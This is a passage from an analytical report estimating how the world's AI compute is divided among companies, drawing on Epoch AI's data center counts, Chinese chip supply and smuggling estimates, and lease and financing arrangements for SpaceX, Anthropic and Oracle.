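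IT power then has to become chips. Each building at the Abilene site in Texas has about 103 MW. At 2,080 watts for each B200-class GPU and about 2.5 H100e per GPU, that gives:

103,000,000 W / 2,080 W ≈ 49,500 GPUs

49,500 × 2.53 ≈ 125,000 H100e (own calculation)

Epoch AI's own figure for the first building is 127,000.

The method can fail badly if researchers misread the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

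A wrong guess about which chips a data center uses can cause even larger errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, at 130,000 H100e. By September the figure was 32,000, according to a copy of the data that Globaia republished. The later figure is based on the assumption that the site runs Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market that has about a seventh of an H100's computing power.

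Epoch AI doesn't know which chips most sites use, so it infers them from its estimates of what each company has been buying. The compute estimate from counting data centers therefore depends partly on the sales data, though the number of buildings and their power capacity come from separate evidence.

### Coverage of the world's stock

Epoch AI launched the hub in November 2025 with 13 US sites, which held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. That share rose to 26 percent in March 2026, 44 percent in September and 46 percent on 3 December. The 90 percent confidence interval for the December figure is 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI gets the world total from chip sales, so the hub can't be used to check that total.

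The missing sites are mostly small or old. Epoch AI generally includes a US site only if it will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, and it focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later. It uses a lower threshold abroad, but Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were in China. Epoch AI has since published an estimate for Huawei's site in Horinger.

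### Owners' shares among the sites

Epoch AI's June 2026 list gives each site's owner and its compute over time. Adding up what each company had running on 31 March gives 4.9 million H100e, slightly below Epoch AI's own total of 5.2 million for that day. We allow three months for installation, so we compare this sum with chips sold by the end of 2025. All sums and percentages below are our own calculations.

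| Owner | Running at listed sites, 31 March 2026 (H100e) | Share of sample | Estimated holdings, end of 2025 (H100e) | Portion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 940,000 | 19% | about 5 million | 19% |
| Amazon | 900,000 | 18% | about 2.5 million | 36% |
| Microsoft | 840,000 | 17% | just under 3.5 million | 24% |
| Meta | 660,000 | 13% | about 2.25 million | 29% |
| SpaceX | 550,000 | 11% | about 550,000 | 100% |
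| Oracle | 295,000 | 6% | just over 1 million | 28% |
| CoreWeave | 170,000 | 4% | 852,000 | 20% |
| All others | 580,000 | 12% | about 4.5 million | 13% |

The hyperscalers have about 73 percent of the compute in the sample, close to their 71 percent share in Epoch AI's sales-based data. This is mildly reassuring, but the individual companies' shares show that the match is partly luck. The sample overstates a company's share when researchers have found a larger portion of its compute than of the world's total. SpaceX owned under 3 percent of the world's stock but has 11 percent of the sample, because it keeps nearly all its chips at two famous sites and Epoch AI has found both. Google spreads its chips over many data centers, and Epoch AI has found less than a fifth of what Google probably owns. The sample includes 11 Google data centers, which average 85,000 H100e each.

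Ownership of the largest data centers doesn't reliably show which companies own the most AI compute. At the end of November 2026, the five largest data centers by compute belonged to SpaceX, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, in that order. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, owned none of the five.

The order in the table also depends on the date. Microsoft's Wisconsin site began running in mid-April with an estimated 450,000 H100e, so on 30 April Microsoft would have come first with 1.29 million. A purchase that appears gradually in sales figures can enter a data center count all at once, months later.

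Epoch AI has found about 28 percent of the compute that the seven named companies own but only 13 percent of the rest. The seven therefore hold 88 percent of the compute in its sample, or 90 percent with the lower figure for Alibaba's Zhangbei site, compared with about 78 percent of the world's stock. Treating the sample as representative would suggest that seven or eight companies own 90 percent of the world's AI compute, but the seven are about 12 percentage points short of that.

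### The 2025 census of AI supercomputers

An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), compiled public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It included any system that, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the computing performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100e, far below the size of most sites in the hub.

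They found that companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. Systems in the United States had around 75 percent of the performance and systems in China around 15 percent. These national shares are based on where the machines are located, regardless of who owns them, and measure performance in 16-bit operations. In H100e, which accounts for faster 8-bit arithmetic, the American total was 850,000 and the Chinese total 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one, compared with five to one in 16-bit operations (own calculation).

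The census covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, despite its low threshold for inclusion. Pilz and colleagues relied largely on announcements, and many owners never make any. Nvidia's customers have some reason to publicize their machines, and Nvidia has a reason to encourage them, but Google gains little from disclosing where its TPUs are. The census included at least a fifth of the Nvidia H100s and H200s produced by late 2024, but less than 4 percent of the TPUs.

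Coverage varied just as much between companies. Pilz and colleagues compared their count with public reports of how many Nvidia chips each company owned at the end of 2024. Their count included 43 percent of Meta's chips, 14 to 25 percent of Microsoft's, 5 percent of Google's, 3 percent of ByteDance's and none of Amazon's, Apple's or Tencent's.

They therefore declined to publish shares for individual companies. In the census, Meta had 149,000 of the 340,000 chips held by the eight companies they compared, or 44 percent. In the public reports, it had 14 to 17 percent of the same companies' chips (own calculation). Errors of this size could change a ranking of companies, but they are too small to overturn the finding that ownership shifted from public to private, and the researchers could check the Chinese total against an outside estimate.

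### SpaceX's two Colossus sites

The SpaceX figure in Epoch AI's ownership data comes from the hub, so the match between the two in the table doesn't independently confirm it. The figure is credible because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it installed.

Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that it added 30,000 B200s that July. An H200 counts as one H100e and a B200 as about 2.5, so the total is about 276,000 H100e. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it announced that the site had more than 220,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 230,000.

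The nearby Colossus 2 began with about 110,000 GB200 processors, according to SpaceX's filing for its share sale. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates this cluster to October 2025 and puts it at 278,000 H100e. The two sites together had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 2.7 percent of the world's stock (own calculation). A SpaceX installation in Atlanta adds 11,000 H100e.

SpaceX may have owned considerably more, because counting data centers leaves out chips that have arrived but aren't yet running. Another 110,000 processors were operating at Colossus 2 by 6 April 2026. If chips start running three months after delivery, SpaceX would have received these around the turn of the year. If they had all arrived by 31 December, the company would have held about 830,000 H100e, or 4 percent of the stock, nearly as much as CoreWeave (own calculation).

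At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, making it the largest AI data center in the world. Including Colossus 1, SpaceX had about 1.75 million, more than three times its total eleven months earlier.

### Oracle and the Abilene site

The sales-based estimate of Oracle's chip purchases can be checked against its largest site, at Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips but other companies own the buildings. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data estimated that the site had about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 250,000 H100e, by September 2025. That is about half of the sales-based estimate of roughly 500,000 H100e for Oracle in the first three quarters of 2025, a plausible share for a company with one dominant AI customer and several smaller ones.

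Epoch AI has since changed the dates. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now puts the site at 127,000 H100e in late September 2025, when only one building was fully running, and at 255,000 on 24 December. The December figure is the better one to compare with Oracle's purchases in the first three quarters, because chips that started running in December were probably bought by about September. By that figure, Abilene still held half of what Oracle had bought, rather than the quarter implied by the September figure.

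This check can show that an estimate of Oracle's purchases is too low, but not that it is too high. Even if Abilene was Oracle's only new site, Oracle needed about 255,000 H100e, or nearly 4 percent of what Nvidia sold in those three quarters (own calculation). Epoch AI's estimate of 7 to 8 percent is well above that minimum. But if Oracle had bought only 5 percent, Abilene would look the same, and Oracle would just have fewer chips elsewhere. The same limit applies to the other hyperscalers. The hub lists fewer chips for each of them than the sales data implies, but the rest may be in buildings that nobody has identified.

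Abilene also shows how quickly a single site can make last year's figures out of date. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began running around 1 November, bringing the site to about 1.02 million H100e. That is roughly as much as Oracle owned worldwide at the end of 2025.

### Owners too small to find

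A site just under the hub's usual threshold of 100 MW could hold about 120,000 H100e of Blackwell chips, or 0.6 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 (own calculation). A company could own that much without appearing in the hub, or several times as much if it spread the chips over a few buildings or rented space in data centers shared with other companies.

Finding a data center doesn't always reveal who owns the chips inside. Of the 580,000 H100e not attributed to the seven named companies in March 2026, 380,000 were at three sites for which Epoch AI listed no chip owner. The largest was DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with 280,000. Some of the chips at these three sites may belong to one of the seven.

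The other two named companies are Alibaba and the cloud company Fluidstack. Together they had about 200,000 H100e on Epoch AI's June list, or 1 percent of the world's stock. The later estimate for Zhangbei halves that total. The combined share of the seven largest known owners is 12 percentage points short of 90 percent, and the hub lists named owners for only one of those points.

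## Evidence on Chinese companies

Chinese companies account for some of the missing 12 percentage points. Epoch AI estimates that they held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about as much as Oracle, and that their share had been falling. Its "China" category covers any company based in mainland China, private or state-owned. There is much less evidence for how that compute is divided among individual companies than for the total.

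### The China total

The total has three parts, which come to about 1.1 million H100e.

| Chips bought by Chinese companies through 2025 | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, legal sales | 400,000 | Nvidia's revenue from China, chip prices |
| AMD, legal sales | 21,500 | AMD's revenue from its China chip |
| Huawei | 710,000 | Analysts' estimates of shipments |

US export rules have barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China since October 2022, so it designed weaker ones for that market. This makes the chips easier to trace, because nearly all of them must have gone to Chinese buyers. The best documented is the H20, which Nvidia sold from early 2024 until a US ban in April 2025. It brought in almost $18 billion, at prices that Epoch AI puts between $10,000 and $15,000:

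$18 billion / $12,000 = 1.5 million chips

1.5 million × 0.15 H100e = 225,000 H100e (own calculation)

Two earlier chips for China, the A800 and H800, are harder to count because Nvidia never reported their sales separately. Epoch AI infers those sales from China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue, which was 19 percent at the time. It also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia's A100s before the first export controls.

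*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses Epoch AI's data to give a fuller breakdown. It lists about 116,000 H800s, which together have half as much compute as the 1.5 million H20s. A company that bought H800s in 2023 could therefore own more compute than one that bought several times as many H20s a year later.

AMD's part is small. It disclosed $390 million in sales of its China chip, the MI308X, in 2025. At $12,000 each, that is 32,500 chips.

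Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than 60 percent of the total and are the least certain part of it. Most analysts put 2024 shipments of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, although the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. For 2025, analysts disagree about how many were the newer 910C, which has more than twice the computing power. SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each.

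Epoch AI gives more weight to SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is far more detailed, and puts the 2025 figure at 530,000 H100e (90 percent confidence interval 450,000 to 620,000). Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000 (own calculation), which is below the interval and suggests that the interval is too narrow. The gap between the two estimates equals 0.7 percent of the world's stock. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, but says this may be wrong.

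Epoch AI's ownership data leaves out China's smaller chip designers. ChinaTalk lists nine of them, including Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent company Cambricon. Their chips add up to about 200,000 H100e, or another 1 percent of the world's stock (own calculation).

An official Chinese figure provides a rough check on Epoch AI's total. According to a government speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. This equals about 800,000 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations (own calculation). Epoch AI's total lies between the two.

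H100e is a poor guide to how useful these chips are. It understates how well the H20 runs trained models by a wide margin, because the chip has unusually fast memory. It may overstate the usefulness of Huawei's chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using them delayed a new model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training, and DeepSeek still ran most of its work on Western hardware.

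### Huawei's Horinger site

Satellite images show where some of Huawei's chips went. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so its buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

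Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. In one satellite image, several cooling fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving, and another image showed what looked like water vapor above a tower. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the IT power of the running buildings at 170 MW and expects the fourth to start in late December 2026.

To estimate the number of chips from power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled the racks with the Ascend models it was selling four months earlier. They estimated 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2. With Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 at the end of November, the proportion falls to 5.5 percent (own calculation).

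Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, while Epoch AI estimates 864 for Abilene in March 2026. A Chinese site that uses Ascend chips therefore needs nearly twice as much power for the same rated compute (own calculation). Estimating China's compute from the power capacity of its data centers, using American ratios, would give a figure that is much too high.

Cottier and Bye used the estimate of Huawei's total sales to infer which chips were in Horinger, so the site can't be used to confirm that estimate. But it does suggest that the chips are widely spread. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger accounted for only 11 percent of the 910Cs. Holding all the Ascends sold by then would take about eleven sites of its size (own calculation). Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely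 to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They are Huawei's own campus at Wuhu and a site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to the data center company VNET.

People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. That would be roughly 180,000 H100e if measured in 8-bit operations, or 370,000 if measured in 16-bit operations (own calculation), but the total may include ordinary computing as well as AI.

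Huawei is unlikely to raise China's share much in the next two years, because it can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Splitting the total among companies

Epoch AI has left the split among Chinese companies for future work. The most useful purchase counts are from 2024, when Omdia estimated that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and Tencent, which runs WeChat, had each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips, slightly more than Meta bought. But many of the Chinese companies' chips were H20s. If all of them were, each order came to about 34,000 H100e, less than a sixth of Meta's (own calculation).

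ByteDance probably also bought about 20,000 chips from Cambricon in 2024. Cambricon disclosed that a single customer accounted for 79 percent of its revenue that year, and analysts widely believe it was ByteDance. Each chip has about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so they add only about 5,000 H100e.

Reports of ByteDance's spending are more recent, but it is difficult to estimate the number of chips from them. 3DTested's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase USD14 billion*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts ByteDance's 2025 spending on Nvidia chips at 85 billion yuan, or about $12 billion. Nvidia's legal sales in China can't account for that much, because it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending April 2025 and almost none afterwards. Either ByteDance spent much of the money on chips outside China, or the figure is wrong. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing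 the *Financial Times*, gives the same 85 billion yuan as ByteDance's budget for AI processors in 2026, so one of the reports may have the wrong year.

ByteDance planned $23 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, citing unnamed sources, that by May the company had raised its plan by at least 25 percent and was giving domestic chips a larger share. If it started from $23 billion, a 25 percent increase would bring the plan to about $29 billion, or 40 percent of what Meta spent in 2025 (own calculation).

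A budget doesn't guarantee that the chips will be delivered, though. At the average 2025 price of Cambricon's main chip, 85 billion yuan would buy 1.4 million chips, nearly three times as many as Cambricon aimed to make in 2026 (own calculation).

ByteDance had hoped to spend much of its money on Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The US government approved H200 exports to China around the end of 2025, but Beijing withheld permission, and Nvidia had shipped none by late January 2026. US licences reportedly allow each customer no more than 75,000 H200s, which equal 75,000 H100e, or under 0.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 (own calculation). There is no reliable figure for how many H200s any Chinese company has received since late January.

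Alibaba and Baidu design some of their own chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's T-Head has sold 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e) and Baidu's Kunlunxin has sold 200,000 (25,800 H100e). Some of these chips went to other companies, so the figures are upper limits on what Alibaba and Baidu kept. Alibaba also has the Zhangbei data center, which Epoch AI now estimates at about 32,000 H100e. There is no sound estimate of how many Nvidia or Huawei chips Baidu has.

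Huawei, the largest seller of Chinese AI chips, also keeps some for its own cloud business. Its Horinger site had about 19,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and 81,000 in November 2026, and its Wuhu site may have added a similar amount by then. Huawei's total could be far higher, because nobody has published what share of its chips it keeps.

No sound estimate in H100e exists for the three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. This is a serious gap because any of them could be among the larger Chinese owners.

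TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes DeepSeek's reported plan for a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI's projection for a future Horinger building implies that each 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100e, so the cluster would have about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger has now (own calculation). It is unclear how much compute DeepSeek owns today. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If Meituan owns those accelerators, China's significant owners of AI compute include companies well beyond its best-known AI companies.

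The table gives rough ranges for the three largest internet companies at the end of 2025. We calculated these ranges ourselves, and they exclude smuggled and rented chips.

| Company | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 39,000 | 305,000 | 0.2–1.5% |
| Alibaba | 32,000 | 340,000 | 0.2–1.7% |
| Tencent | 34,000 | 270,000 | 0.2–1.4% |
| All three | 105,000 | 915,000 | 0.5–4.6% |

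The low figures count only the 2024 orders, which are treated as H20s, and Alibaba's Zhangbei site. The high figures assume that each company bought about 23 percent of all Nvidia's legal sales in China, or 92,000 H100e. That share comes from Omdia's figure of 230,000 chips, out of the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia shipped in 2024, and assumes that Alibaba bought as much as the other two. The high figures also assign each company a quarter of Huawei's output, or about 178,000 H100e. They assign all of Cambricon's main chips to ByteDance and all of T-Head's to Alibaba.

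The high figures are deliberately generous. Under them, the three companies would together own three quarters of Huawei's chips, leaving little for Huawei, the telecom operators and everybody else. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Chinese developers also tend to choose Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. Even under the high figures, other Chinese owners would have more than 400,000 H100e, about 2 percent of the world's stock.

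### Smuggled chips

The ranges above could be too low if the companies also hold smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, slightly more than SpaceX had at the time.

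Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first is based on evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, which amount to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that compute. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it imported.

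Epoch AI then lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25 percent of diverted compute has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The second adjustment matters more, because the estimate varies eightfold across that range. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

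The second estimate starts from the black market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Reporters found dozens of sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that each sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher limit for the months after the H20 ban. The estimate then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is 700,000 H100e.

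Epoch AI combined the two estimates by simulating both and averaging the results, giving more weight to the first. Averaging makes the final interval narrower than either original. That would be justified if the estimates were independent, but some cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

ChinaTalk's own median is lower, at 452,000 H100e. It gives only limited support because both estimates build on a 2025 study of smuggling in 2024 that Grunewald and Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after a single case, the Supermicro indictment, became public.

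Smuggled chips don't add to the world's stock, because Nvidia already recorded their sale to another buyer. Epoch AI assumes that they didn't come from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceX, so counting them as Chinese means moving them out of the "Other" category. This raises China's holdings to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world's stock, with a range of roughly 7 to 14 percent (own calculation).

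Most of the companies that have smuggled chips haven't been identified, because the evidence comes mainly from middlemen such as brokers, front companies and online sellers. The few known buyers are varied. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and a seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI therefore shows smuggled chips as a separate category. It doesn't know how many of their owners also bought chips legally, so the effect of smuggling on the number of companies that control 90 percent of AI compute is also unknown.

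### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies also use advanced chips that never enter China. US rules stop Nvidia from selling them its Blackwell chips, but renting the same chips from a cloud company is generally legal. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 38,000 H100e, more than Tencent's Nvidia order for 2024 if that order was all H20s (own calculation). Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity for five to seven years.

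ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known projects and multiplied the total to allow for unknown ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance have in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI found 280,000 H100e at DayOne Nusajaya, also in Johor, but the location alone doesn't show who owns or uses them.

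*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets much wider limits. King calculates that Chinese companies could rent at most 9 million H100e, and only by renting everything available. He started with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American AI laboratories use left 11 million, and a closer look at the "Other" category reduced this to 9 million. Journalists have reported rentals totaling about 670,000 H100e, which King considers closer to the truth.

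Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so the chips ByteDance rents from Oracle count towards Oracle's 5 percent of the world's stock. Adding them to ByteDance's total would count them twice. If a Chinese company secretly owned Blackwell chips through a foreign subsidiary, the chips would probably appear under "Other", because the "China" category consists almost entirely of Huawei chips and other chips designed for the Chinese market.

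ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, or 14 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached the same number by estimating how much compute China's AI models need. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the second figure depends on an assumed rate of use. The article estimates that the models need at least about 558,000 H100e and assumes that only 20 percent of the full fleet is in use. At 30 percent, the total would be 1.9 million (own calculation).

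The balance between renting and owning may change in 2027. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their planned spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026) reports that Tencent may move as much as half, though all three are waiting for details of new US rules. If a company stops renting Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia and buys Huawei Ascend chips instead, the share of the world's compute that it owns rises, even if it has less compute to use.

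## Evidence from leases, loans and cloud contracts

Like Chinese companies that use chips owned by others, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. The companies they rent from may in turn lease the hardware from an investment fund. Loan documents, share-sale filings and cloud contracts help identify which of these companies could turn a machine off and keep it off.

### The Valor fund's chips at SpaceX

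SpaceX leases a large part of its AI hardware. In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo Global Management announced that it had led a $3.5 billion financing for a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, a major investor in Elon Musk's companies. The fund was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200 processors, to lease to xAI, which SpaceX acquired the following month. According to Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026), Nvidia was an anchor investor in the fund, so it helped finance the purchase of its own chips.

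The buyer is a new company, VCI Asset Holdings 2 LLC. Valor's investors put in $1.9 billion and Apollo's group lent the other $3.5 billion. The company buys GPUs directly from the manufacturer and leases them to SpaceX for five years. The rent supports the debt, which carries 7.375 percent interest, and SpaceX guarantees the lease, according to Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*. The lease is "triple net", so the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance on top of the rent. VCI Asset Holdings 2 holds title to the chips, but SpaceX runs them and pays nearly all the operating costs.

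At Epoch AI's estimated Blackwell prices, $5.4 billion would buy at most 130,000 to 160,000 GPUs, or about 325,000 to 415,000 H100e (own calculation). The real number is probably lower because the money also pays for other equipment. This purchase is only part of what SpaceX leases. Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* puts the AI lease obligations involving xAI and Valor at $20 billion.

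SpaceX records such leases as debt. It owed about $23 billion at the end of 2025, up from $14 billion a year earlier. *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) traces much of the debt to a lease with Valor. That supports Epoch AI's decision to treat SpaceX as the owner.

SpaceX trains its Grok models at Colossus 2, but since May 2026 it has also rented capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Google's contract with SpaceX has the same notice period. Sridhar Tayur, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2026) that SpaceX could use the clause to reclaim the machines if it suddenly needed them for Grok.

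SpaceX could also shut the machines down. It could turn off the ones it uses itself immediately, as long as it kept paying Valor's vehicle. It could turn off the rest after giving Anthropic and Google three months' notice, or sooner if both agreed. Apollo and Valor have a financial claim on the chips, but they have published no lease term that would let them stop the machines while SpaceX pays its rent.

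### The TPU vehicle for Anthropic

In early June 2026, Apollo and Blackstone, another large investment firm, completed a much bigger deal for Anthropic. A special purpose vehicle borrows money to buy Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Epoch AI puts the debt at $34.5 billion, for more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems. Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) reports that the TPUs will go to sites operated by the cloud company Fluidstack, starting in mid-2026. The sites are reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment.

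Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, also guarantees most of the loan. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could have the chips sold. If the sale raised less than Anthropic owed, Broadcom would cover the shortfall for the holders of the safer layers of debt. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, count about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom's obligation begins only after a default, so the guarantee gives it no control over the chips while Anthropic keeps paying.

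Epoch AI planned to revisit its rule of assigning every TPU to Google once Broadcom began selling them to outside customers. Google designed the chips sold to these customers, but it doesn't own, run or use them.

It is less obvious who should replace Google as the owner. The vehicle holds title, but it exists to borrow money and collect rent. Fluidstack runs the sites and could presumably cut the power, but the TPUs are there for Anthropic to use. Anthropic has the lease, so it can leave the chips idle as long as it pays. Anthropic is therefore the best company to count, although a careful agreement would also include Fluidstack.

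A list based on legal title would leave out nearly all the compute that Anthropic's newly signed leases will bring under its control. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Even if all of that had gone to TPUs, at Epoch AI's estimated price of $12,000 each, it would have bought only about 40,000 chips, or 92,000 H100e (own calculation).

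### Oracle's chips at Abilene

At Abilene, Oracle buys the chips, runs them and rents them to OpenAI, while other companies own the buildings. Oracle is the company to count, because OpenAI could not turn the machines back on if Oracle turned them off. Oracle might owe OpenAI compensation for an abrupt shutdown, but the terms on which it could suspend service aren't public. The building owners would still receive their rent, so they would have no reason to interfere.

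| | Valor's vehicle | TPU vehicle | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title to the chips | VCI Asset Holdings 2 | Special purpose vehicle | Oracle |
| Runs the machines | SpaceX | Fluidstack operates the sites | Oracle |
| Uses them | SpaceX, possibly Anthropic and Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Owner under Epoch AI's 2025 rules | SpaceX | Google | Oracle |
| Could lawfully switch them off | SpaceX, after 90 days where it rents them out | Probably Anthropic, with Fluidstack's help | Oracle, on terms that aren't public |

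### Leasing on a larger scale

These vehicles still hold a small part of the world's AI compute, but their share is growing quickly. In October 2026, SpaceX announced that Apollo would finance about $40 billion of chips for it, on leases that each last a little over five years (Reuters, *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*, 2026). The chips are Nvidia's Vera Rubins, the generation after Blackwell. Campbell's *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips* describes Apollo as a big new player in the AI race.

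The deal had grown by the time SpaceX signed it on 1 December. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) sets out the terms from SpaceX's filing. A company managed by an Apollo affiliate buys the equipment in batches. SpaceX pays 15 percent of the price before each purchase and the rest over 19 quarters, with interest of about 8.28 percent a year. Once it has paid everything, it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum. If it ends the deal early, it owes the outstanding balance and an extra payment to compensate the lender.

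This lease is very close to buying the chips on credit. Apollo's company will hold title for about five years, but SpaceX chooses the data centers, runs the machines and can keep them at the end. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) compares the lease with an earlier $44 billion financing that involved Apollo and Goldman Sachs. The $44 billion may be the debt behind the same lease, since 85 percent of $51.3 billion is $43.6 billion (own calculation). Adding the two figures could count the same chips twice.

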